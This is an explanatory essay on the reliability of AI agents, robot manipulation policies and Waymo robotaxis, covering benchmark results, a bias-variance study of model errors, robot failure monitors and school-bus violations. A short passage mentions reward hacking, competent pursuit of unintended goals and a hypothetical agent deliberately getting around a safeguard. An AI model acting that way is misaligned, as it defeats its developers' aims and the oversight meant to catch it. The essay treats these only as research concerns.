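| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 8.1% |
| Mean of all ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

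GLM-4.5 Air scored highest on the shortest tasks but came fourth on the longest, so a test of short tasks would have been a poor way to choose a model for long ones.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant error rate would predict, but their own time ranges don't support this for Qwen3 30B. They treat the 30–120 minute tasks as about four times as long as the shortest ones, which predicts a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%. The measured rate was 22%. By their time ranges, these tasks are at least six times as long, which predicts a rate of at most 19%. Measured in human time, success on the longest tasks fell much more slowly than a constant error rate would predict, and the average rose slightly between the last two groups.

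The type of work mattered as much as the length. Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for each part of a task. In software engineering, average credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Document tasks give the agent fewer chances to make a mistake, because one that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

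They see the early failures as a sign of persistent errors. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first part of the task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. But if mistakes only built up over a run, the first part should suffer least, so these failures may mean that the long tasks were also harder from the beginning. The harness also stopped a run after a fixed number of steps or 120,000 tokens of input, which probably counted against long tasks.

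Another of their measures divides the variance of results on the two longer groups of tasks by the variance on the two shorter groups. The four best models had ratios of about 2.4 to 2.6, and the others had ratios below 1.3. Khanal and colleagues regard a high ratio as a sign of capability and recommend looking for it when choosing a model. But the variance of a pass-or-fail result with average p is p(1 − p), so the averages account for most of this pattern. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% to 83.2%, which alone would raise the variance by a factor of 2.4, and the reported ratio was 2.6. A model that scored 83% on both the shorter and longer tasks would have a ratio of about one, even though it did as well as MiniMax M2.5 on the longer tasks.

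They also tried to detect the moment when a run falls apart, which they call a meltdown. Their program looks at the agent's last five tool calls and calculates the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of calls to tool i. A sudden rise to a high value means that the agent has begun switching among many tools. The program flagged up to 19% of runs by the strongest models, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to more ambitious plans. An agent that repeats one call over and over has an entropy of zero, however, so this measure would miss the loops that ended several vending machine runs. The harness needed a separate rule to stop agents that repeated themselves.

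In the second harness, the agent could write notes that it would see again on every turn. For each of the ten models, this lowered the partial-credit score on long tasks or left it unchanged. Extra memory had not helped in the vending machine simulation either.

### The same mistake or a different one each time

The results so far show how often agents fail on long tasks, but not whether they fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used a standard decomposition from statistics to find out:

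error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from run to run. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time also has a squared error of 9, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

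incoherence = variance / error.

Incoherence is 0 if every run makes the same mistake and 1 if the mistakes cancel out on average. On a single task scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with success rate p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives an incoherence of p. An agent that passes 99 times in 100 is very reliable but has an incoherence of 0.99, because incoherence doesn't measure how often the agent is wrong. Chance lapses are highly incoherent by this measure, unlike errors caused by missing skills. A triggered lapse could be either, depending on the test. KataGo's errors would look like variance over a sample of ordinary games but like bias if a tester replayed the same ring position.

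Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety questions. In every case, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On a given question, errors were much more incoherent in runs where a model happened to reason for longer than its median. Raising the model's reasoning budget setting made errors only slightly more coherent.

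The effect of model size was less consistent. On easy tasks, larger models' errors were more coherent, but on hard tasks size made no difference or increased incoherence. The researchers also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that repeatedly moves towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew, which means that the larger networks improved more at aiming for the lowest point than at reaching it reliably.

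Taking the majority answer from several runs reduces variance. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right about 97% of the time. This works for questions, but if an agent deletes a file in one of three runs, a vote afterward doesn't restore it. A developer could still have several copies of the agent propose an action and compare the proposals before carrying one out.

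### Accidents or wrong goals

A long-standing concern about advanced AI is that a system might competently pursue a goal nobody intended. Hägele and colleagues argue that their results suggest failures resembling industrial accidents are relatively more likely. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Because bias comes partly from training a model on a badly chosen objective, they still recommend more research on that problem and on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what its developers wanted.

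Critics object that incoherence does not measure whether a model has a goal. *A variance-first framing for drift and long-horizon reliability*, a forum post, relays their objection secondhand and separates three questions: whether a system gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it contradicts itself within one run, and whether it keeps pursuing an objective. The study measured only the first. The post says one of the study's authors later suggested a narrower name, something like error consistency across samples. The forum rejected the post for relying too much on AI-written text, so its account of the debate deserves some caution.

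The objection is sound because the formula contains nothing about goals. An agent trying to steal money might use a different trick in each run and succeed only sometimes, so its results would vary a great deal even though its aim never changed. A model that always misreads the same word in a question would have high bias but no hidden aim. Low variance in results is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable goal.

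The tests also had known correct answers, such as the right option or a set of program tests, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can say about open-ended or hidden goals. Incoherence describes the mix of errors rather than the damage they do. If 99 of 100 failures were scattered mistakes and one was a deliberate attempt to get around a safeguard, that one could still be the most dangerous.

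## Robot arms and the monitors that watch them work

Software tests are easy to repeat, but someone has to watch a robot arm during every trial and put the objects back afterwards. Researchers therefore judge most robots on few attempts. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) puts the usual number at 20 to 30 real trials.

A manipulation policy controls a robot's arms and grippers as it handles objects. Many recent policies learn by imitation. People steer the robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control, and a neural network learns to produce similar movements from the camera images. The standard score is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot finishes the task. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) criticized papers for often publishing this figure with little or no information about the number of trials,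 what counted as a success or how the robot failed.

### What a few dozen trials can show

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a success rate. If a robot succeeds in k of n trials, p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, the ends of the 95% interval are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automating robot training, lists the intervals for ten trials. The table extends them to larger tests.

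| Trials | Half succeed | Nine tenths succeed | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24–76% | 60–98% | 72–100% |
| 20 | 30–70% | 70–97% | 84–100% |
| 50 | 37–63% | 79–96% | 93–100% |
| 200 | 43–57% | 85–93% | 98–100% |

Tests of this size provide very little information about rare lapses. A robot that fails once in 100 attempts has about a 61% chance of completing 50 trials without a failure, and by the 3/n rule such a result only puts the failure rate below about 6%. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a robot that opened push doors 11 times in a row and pull doors 12 times in a row. The paper calls this a reliability milestone, but 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 76%.

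It is also hard to compare policies reliably with small tests. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), if two policies are tested 20 times each and their success rates differ by 18 percentage points, there is still more than a one-in-ten chance that the lower-scoring policy is better. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a test needs about 356 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 60% from one of 70% at the usual 5% significance level.

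Choosing the best result after testing biases the score upward, and the interval doesn't account for this. *SuperSuit* (2026) reports the best of three saved versions of each policy, each tested 20 times, and warns that this raises the published rates. If all three versions had a true success rate of 80% and their results were independent, the best would score about 87% on average.

Current benchmarks still run few trials per task. *RoboDojo* (2026) ranks policies on 18 real tasks with ten trials each. The 180 trials give a fairly precise average, but a policy that succeeds in nine of ten trials on one task could have a true success rate of anywhere from 60% to 98% on that task.

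### Toyota Research Institute's 1,800 trials

Toyota Research Institute tested its robots much more thoroughly. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues studied large behaviour models, which are single networks trained on many manipulation tasks. They trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then trained it further on individual tasks and compared each resulting policy with one trained only on that task.

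Each policy had 50 real trials per task in each set of conditions, and usually 200 in simulation. For every starting arrangement of the objects, the tester ran all the policies in random order, without knowing which one was running. The tester restored the arrangement by matching the live camera picture to a saved image. The comparison used 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

Five of the real tasks were long and difficult. In one, the robot had to core an apple, halve it, slice it, wipe the knife and put it in its sheath. Testers answered 14 yes-or-no questions about this task, such as whether the robot had cored the apple. The share of "yes" answers gave a task-completion score. Other staff rechecked about 27% of all the real trials and disagreed with 2.3% of the success verdicts and 6.3% of the answers.

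The completion scores distinguished between the policies more often than the success rates did. The table gives the number of long tasks on which the large behaviour model was better by a statistically significant margin.

| Conditions | By success rate | By task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Simulation, normal | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Simulation, altered lighting and cameras | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

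Success rates on the long tasks were often low, so many trials of both policies scored zero. On the apple task and another that involved fitting a bicycle part, the large behaviour model completed some steps in every trial, while the single-task policy sometimes completed none. Success rates don't show this difference between the policies' worst trials, because a partly completed trial also scores zero.

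Partial scores can also reduce testing. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that its method for comparing policies, which accepts partial scores, needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard methods. But a completion score is still an average and can hide a dangerous lapse. A robot that completed every step of the apple task except the last two, sheathing the knife and putting it away, would leave a bare blade on the table and still score 12 out of 14, or 86%.

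Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, because many of the effects in their own study were detectable only with unusually large tests. Their intervals cover the variation between trials of one trained network. Training the same policy again could give a different result, but they did not have the resources to measure that.

### False starts, missed grasps and dropped objects

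One of the simulated tasks was to turn a cup upside down. After extra training on this task, the large behaviour model succeeded in 33.5% of 200 trials, compared with 68.5% for the single-task policy. In 89 of the trials, the robot stayed in its starting position until time ran out. It succeeded in about 60% of the trials in which it moved, so failure to start, rather than poor handling of the cup, caused much of the gap.

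The hesitation probably came from the demonstrations, some of which began with a pause because the operator was slow to start or the software was still loading. When Barreiros and colleagues removed these pauses from the first stage of training, the robots started moving much sooner. But the model also carried out the wrong task more often when tested before its extra training on single tasks. The researchers suspect that the still images at the start had taught it to pay attention to the written instruction. Oddly, the robot did not freeze on the cup task when they changed the lighting and scenery.

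A robot can mishandle an object in different ways even when the task stays the same. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how one policy failed to put a square nut on a peg in simulation. The nut slipped out of the gripper early in some trials and late in others. In other trials, it landed on the peg at an angle or the robot never picked it up. Policies succeeded in at least 90% of trials on this task, so these failures were lapses in a skill the robot already had.

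A policy may also carry on after such an error as if nothing had happened. *SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025) shows simulated robots that miss an object with the gripper and then make the movements of putting it down anyway. In other trials, a robot can get stuck repeating the same movements, and Toyota's testers had instructions to stop a trial when this happened. Toyota's network receives only its two most recent observations, which cover a fraction of a second, so its input doesn't show that it has already missed the same grasp several times. This probably makes such loops more likely.

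Success rates also depend on how long testers wait for the robot to recover. When the task was turning a mug upright, the large behaviour model succeeded in 88% of real trials, where a person decided when to stop each trial. When Barreiros and colleagues applied the simulator's time limit to the same recordings, the figure fell to 50%. Many of the successes therefore came in trials where the robot was slow, started on the wrong object, or made a mistake and corrected it.

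### Sentinel compares successive plans

A runtime monitor is a separate program that follows an agent during an episode and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. Reading a transcript afterwards may be soon enough for a language agent, but a robot may need to stop before it knocks something over. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, a monitor that checks for both erratic movement and lack of progress.

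The check for erratic movement uses the way many robot policies plan. Toyota's policy, for example, predicts its next 16 movements, carries out eight of them and then predicts another 16. The last eight movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. If the robot is working normally, the two should roughly agree. Sentinel measures the agreement as follows:

1. Each time the policy plans, Sentinel draws many possible plans from it.
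2. It calculates a statistical distance D between the overlapping parts of the old and new sets of plans.
3. It adds up these distances over the run to get a score, η = ΣD.
4. It raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold γ.

Comparing sets of plans avoids false alarms when there are several good ways to move. A robot may pass an obstacle on the left or the right, so two single plans can differ by chance. The distance between two sets grows only when the whole mixture of plans changes.

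Agia and colleagues set γ with conformal prediction, a method that uses past results to limit the rate of false alarms. They chose the score that 95% of their collected successful runs stayed below. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as n earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1, so the chance that it exceeds every earlier score is 1/(n + 1). Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% therefore takes at least 19 successful runs, and guaranteeing 1% takes at least 99. The guarantee doesn't cover changed conditions or how many failures the monitor will catch.

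A robot can also fail while its plans agree, for example by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. To catch such failures, Sentinel sends a video of the run so far to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The model also receives a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, which Agia and colleagues considered acceptable because a stalled robot is less urgent than an erratic one.

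They tested both parts on a real robot that pushed a chair, with ten successful and ten failed runs.

| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan comparison | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 seconds |
| GPT-4o watching video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 seconds |
| Sentinel (either one) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds |

These rates are uncertain because each comes from only ten trials. By the Wilson formula, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%, and the false-alarm rate anywhere from 2% to 40%. Agia and colleagues also set the threshold from only ten successful runs, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%.

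Larger tests in simulation support combining the two checks. On failures that mostly involved lack of progress, the plan comparison alone caught 44% and Sentinel caught 93%, though Sentinel's false alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher. Sentinel generally reports failures as they happen and isn't designed to predict them.

### FAIL-Detect learns only from successes

A robot can drop a nut in too many ways to collect an example of each. Xu and colleagues, most of them at Toyota Research Institute, built FAIL-Detect, which learns what successful runs look like and treats large departures from them as failures.

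The most accurate version of FAIL-Detect trains a network to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a standard bell-curve distribution. Each observation combines features of the camera images with the positions of the robot's joints and grippers. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce larger noise than familiar ones, so FAIL-Detect uses the noise's squared length as its warning score.

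The alarm threshold changes during the run, because a score that is normal while the robot grips a towel may be abnormal while it reaches for one. Xu and colleagues average the scores of some successful runs at each moment. Then, in a separate group of successful runs, they measure each run's largest departure from that average. The threshold is the average plus a margin that covers 95% of these largest departures. By the same ranking argument as before, a new successful run should stay below the threshold from start to finish about 95% of the time.

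Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the mean of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm. It averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots that folded towels and wiped up spills. A balanced accuracy of 76% could mean that the monitor detects 57% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successful runs, or that it detects 82% and raises false alarms on 30%. Both averages use whichever version of the warning score did best in each setting, so choosing a version in advance would probably give somewhat worse results.

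FAIL-Detect was much faster than Sentinel's plan comparison, taking 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step, while drawing 256 plans took 1.45 seconds. Its alarms also came earlier. On the nut task, a successful run took about 151 steps, but the plan comparison raised its alarms after 352 steps on average. One likely reason is that its threshold comes from the total score of a complete successful run, so a failing robot that is only slightly more erratic than usual must run longer than a successful one to reach it. When Xu and colleagues gave the plan comparison a threshold that changed over time, the average fell to 119 steps. They did not include Sentinel's video check in the comparison.

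The monitor raised far more false alarms when conditions changed. Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel before the robot started, or replaced a white towel with a green one. With a threshold set from ordinary runs, most versions of the monitor did worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but someone has to collect those runs first. Xu and colleagues add that many successes in the new conditions were slow or jerky, so some alarms may have been reasonable.

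### SAFE reads the policy's internal signals

Sentinel and FAIL-Detect both need successful runs of the task they monitor. That is a problem for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and can attempt tasks they were not trained on. According to Gu and colleagues, such models succeed on up to 80 or 90% of familiar tasks but only 30 to 60% of new ones.

SAFE monitors these models using the numbers in the policy's last layer at each step, before the policy converts them into a movement. Gu and colleagues plotted these numbers for many runs and found that failing runs on different tasks ended up in the same region of the plot. One run moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot.

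They then trained a small network to recognise the difference. Its input is the vector of internal numbers eₜ, and its output g(eₜ) passes through a function σ that squeezes it to between 0 and 1. The warning score adds up these outputs over the run so far:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

Training raises the scores of failed runs and lowers those of successful ones. It requires only one label per run, not the moment when the robot went wrong. The alarm threshold comes from successful runs on familiar tasks, using the same method as FAIL-Detect.

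Gu and colleagues measured how well the scores separate failures from successes using the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. On simulated tasks that the monitor had not trained on, SAFE averaged 78%, compared with 74% for the best alternative and 65% for Sentinel's plan comparison, which used only ten sampled plans here instead of 256. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step.

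A sum of positive numbers can only rise, and failed runs often last longer than successful ones, so part of the separation might come from length alone. Another version of SAFE scores each step separately and reached 77%, which suggests that adding up the scores makes little difference. SAFE also did best on a real robot, in a test with 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks. In that test, it raised alarms after the policy froze or an object slipped from the gripper.

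| | Sentinel | FAIL-Detect | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Disagreement between plans, lack of progress on video | Unfamiliar observations | Policy's internal numbers |
| Failed runs needed for training | No | No | Yes |
| Works on new tasks without new runs | Video check only | No | Yes |
| Time per check | 1.45 seconds for plans, 14 for video | 0.03–0.04 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |

Two monitors from autumn 2026 remove some of these requirements. *Progress Probes P²* also uses a policy's internal numbers but trains only on successful demonstrations. It estimates how far the task has progressed and raises an alarm when progress departs from the expected course. Its ROC-AUC was about 79% on six simulated tasks and 78% on six real ones, matching or beating SAFE. *RAFAIL* tracks the relationships between objects that matter for a task. A vision-language model labels successful demonstrations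 in advance, so the monitor doesn't have to wait for that model while the robot is working. It also needs no access to the policy's internals.

### Why most alarms can be false

The tests of Sentinel and SAFE on real robots used equal numbers of failed and successful runs. A good robot rarely fails in ordinary use, so a much larger share of the alarms there would be false.

Suppose a robot fails in 1% of episodes, and its monitor detects 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful episodes. In 10,000 episodes, the robot fails 100 times and the monitor catches 90 of these failures. It also raises 495 false alarms in the 9,900 successful episodes. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. In general, with failure rate p, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

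dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

The table keeps the same monitor and changes only the robot's failure rate.

| Episodes that fail | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

In the chair-pushing test, 10 of Sentinel's 11 alarms signaled real failures. If the robot failed only 1% of the time and Sentinel's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about 9% of its alarms would signal real failures. The alarms therefore become less trustworthy as the robot improves, and people who learn that most of them are false may stop checking them carefully.

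The monitor in the example is also better than SAFE or *Progress Probes*. If the scores of failed and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with a ROC-AUC of 78% detects about 29% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Detecting 90% at the same false-alarm rate would take a ROC-AUC of about 98%.

If 1% of runs fail, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be real. Guaranteeing that rate with conformal prediction would require about 110 successful runs in the same conditions, several times more than Xu and colleagues had for their real robots.

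Sentinel combines two checks and stops the robot if either raises an alarm, which catches more failures but adds false alarms. Requiring two monitors to agree reduces false alarms but lets more failures through. If both monitors had the rates in the example and made independent errors, about 77% of their joint alarms would be real, but they would miss 19% of failures instead of 10%. Real monitors would probably share some errors, since an unusual towel might confuse both.

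A monitor can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. In the example, it reduces unnoticed failures from 100 to 10. If an alarm only makes the robot check its grip again, 495 unnecessary checks in 10,000 episodes take little time, but if each alarm makes someone walk across a factory floor, the owner may well turn the monitor off.

### Recovery and long unattended runs

A robot that can correct its own mistakes needs fewer alarms and less help. *HyperSim* (2026) therefore reports success on the first attempt separately from success within three attempts, which is much like pass@3. A large gap between the two figures suggests that the robot fails by chance, because further attempts won't help a robot that always misses objects in one corner of the table.

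Recovery matters most in long runs. Suppose a robot repeats a 30-second task and makes a mistake in 1% of cycles. If a person has to fix every mistake, the robot has about a 30% chance of working for an hour without help and almost no chance of lasting 13 hours. If it corrects nine out of ten mistakes by itself, its chances rise to 89% for one hour and 21% for 13 hours.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, cites a report that robots running the π*0.6 model made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two. The survey cautions that a long run doesn't by itself show how much of the time the robot was working or how much human help it needed, and recommends reporting interventions per hour of operation.

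*Habilis-β* (2026) describes a test that counts interventions while a robot repeats a task for a fixed time, typically an hour. Testers rearrange the scene only when necessary. They record an intervention if the robot exceeds the time limit for a cycle or an operator has to stop it, and then let the run continue. Ordinary trials begin with every object in its place, so they miss problems that build up from one cycle to the next, such as a cup that ends up slightly further out of reach each time.

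An hour is still short for measuring rare failures. By the 3/n rule, one hour without interventions only shows that the robot probably needs fewer than three interventions an hour. Thirteen hours without any would lower that limit to about one every four hours.

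## Driverless taxis and stopped school buses

Taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have over that distance. Yet in autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, and the problem did not appear in its crash statistics.

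### Crash rates over 271 million miles

Waymo counts crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It compares them with human drivers' crashes in police records from the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. Crashes count regardless of who was at fault.

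| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected for human drivers. Its advantage was much smaller for rear-end crashes that caused injuries, which were 48% below the human rate.

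The human rate for injuries is adjusted for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would be 74%, which is still large. The figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, but by the 3/n rule its true rate there could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22.

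The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own analysis of earlier data in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It counted only crashes serious enough for a police report and found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance and because the worst crashes are rare. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, adds in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo drove most of its miles with older software, so those miles may not show how safe the current version is.

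### What the cameras on school buses recorded

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding sign on the side, is out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency learned of the incident from the news media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely.

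The Atlanta case led the Austin school district in Texas to check its own video. The district has had cameras on all its buses since 2016 to catch drivers who pass illegally, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. A district police officer told FOX 7 Austin that the district's bus drivers had not reported any problems with Waymos (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).

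By 20 November, the district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. In its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district demanded that the company stop driving for about four hours every morning and four every afternoon, but Waymo declined. Atlanta's schools recorded at least six violations, according to Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025).

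Crash rates don't measure these violations. When a car passes a bus illegally and hurts nobody, the number of crashes stays the same and the miles driven go up slightly. Even an occasional injury would barely change the rate. If Waymo's cars had made 1,000 illegal passes and injured one child, Waymo's total would rise from about 182 injury crashes to 183, and the rate would still round to 0.67 per million miles. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation. The injury figures include that crash because the child had minor injuries, but they include none of the violations in Austin.

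### The software behind the recall

Waymo explained the fault in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 software update changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The feature could then wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this before the update. Similarly, a single training update could make one of the simulated walkers fall.

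Most of the fleet received this software in mid-September. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the rate of illegal passes, and the company installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles in the nine weeks between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair. That is about 7% of Waymo's total, so a fault in one version can have little effect on the overall average even if it causes crashes.

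If Waymo's explanation is right, these were triggered lapses, in which cars that could stop correctly for buses drove on whenever their software determined that the car was in the way. That probably doesn't explain every violation. Koopman points out that many of the cars on video never visibly stopped or slowed down, and the district's count begins in August, before most cars had the new software. Some cars may have failed to recognise the bus's signals. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to improve this recognition.

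### Violations after the fix

The violations continued after the repair. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists incidents on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. By mid-January the district's total was 24.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, described the January incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The car had stopped correctly and moved on because of a person's mistake, so a test of the driving software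 alone might not have revealed this failure.

The NTSB later added an incident on 25 March to its inquiry, according to Audacy. It has not yet announced a probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

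NHTSA has probably counted many incidents besides the 24 in Austin. According to the district's letter, only five of its first 19 violations came after 5 November, so at least 14 of the 24 happened before the repair was complete. Most incidents can have come after the repair only if NHTSA counted others, from later months or other places. The rate could have fallen a good deal even if most incidents came after the repair, because the faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, whereas almost a year has passed since the repair and the fleet has been growing.

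Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March. If the cameras in Austin kept running and the district kept issuing tickets, this is good evidence of improvement there. With no violations in, say, 15 weeks of school, the 3/n rule would put the rate below about one every five weeks, compared with 1.5 a week in autumn 2025. The lack of citations is weaker evidence about places where school buses have no cameras, because a violation there may never lead to a ticket.

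### The missing number of encounters

Calculating the cars' lapse rate requires knowing how many times they encountered a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* required Waymo to state this number for each car, but neither NHTSA nor Waymo has published the answer. Waymo presumably has at least an estimate, since its engineers noticed a rise in the rate.

The true lapse rate is therefore unknown. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the number of encounters, using Austin's 1.5 violations a week and Koopman's figure of 200 Waymo cars.

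| Encounters per week in Austin (assumed) | Encounters per car | Lapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | One every four weeks | 3% |
| 200 | One a week | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | One every school day | 0.15% |
| 5,000 | Five every school day | 0.03% |

The highest rate is 100 times the lowest. Chance variation in the number of violations matters much less, because a count of 19 is compatible with an expected count of about 11 to 30.

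*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports the only public clue, a statement by Waymo's safety chief that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. Austin accounts for about 8% of Waymo's miles. If it also has 8% of the encounters, 3,000 a week nationally would mean about 230 in Austin and a lapse rate of about 0.6%, while 9,000 would mean a rate of about 0.2%. These rates suggest that the cars usually stop correctly, but the count may include buses that were not loading or unloading children, which would make the true rate higher. "Safely" could also include illegal passes in which nobody was hurt.

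The same gap makes it hard to compare Waymo with human drivers. When Waymo announced the recall, it said the fix had made its cars better than people in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman argues that the cars were much worse. Austin's 24 violations amount to 12 for every 100 Waymo cars, compared with roughly one for every 100 local cars based on the district's 7,000 or so tickets to all drivers. But a taxi is on the road much more than a private car. NHTSA's figures of 2,000 cars and two million miles a week imply about 1,000 miles per car each week. If that is four times what a private car drives, Waymo's rate per mile would be about three times the human rate instead of 12 times. This estimate also assumes that both kinds of car meet the same number of buses per mile.

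The district's police also observed that about 98% of ticketed drivers did not get a second ticket that semester, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The 98% figure is weaker evidence of learning than it sounds, because if only about 1% of cars get a ticket in a semester, and tickets are random, more than 99% of ticketed drivers would avoid a second one even if they had learned nothing. The comparison still points to a real difference, because a ticket affects one human driver, while Waymo's cars share their software, so an error can recur across the whole fleet until the company corrects it.

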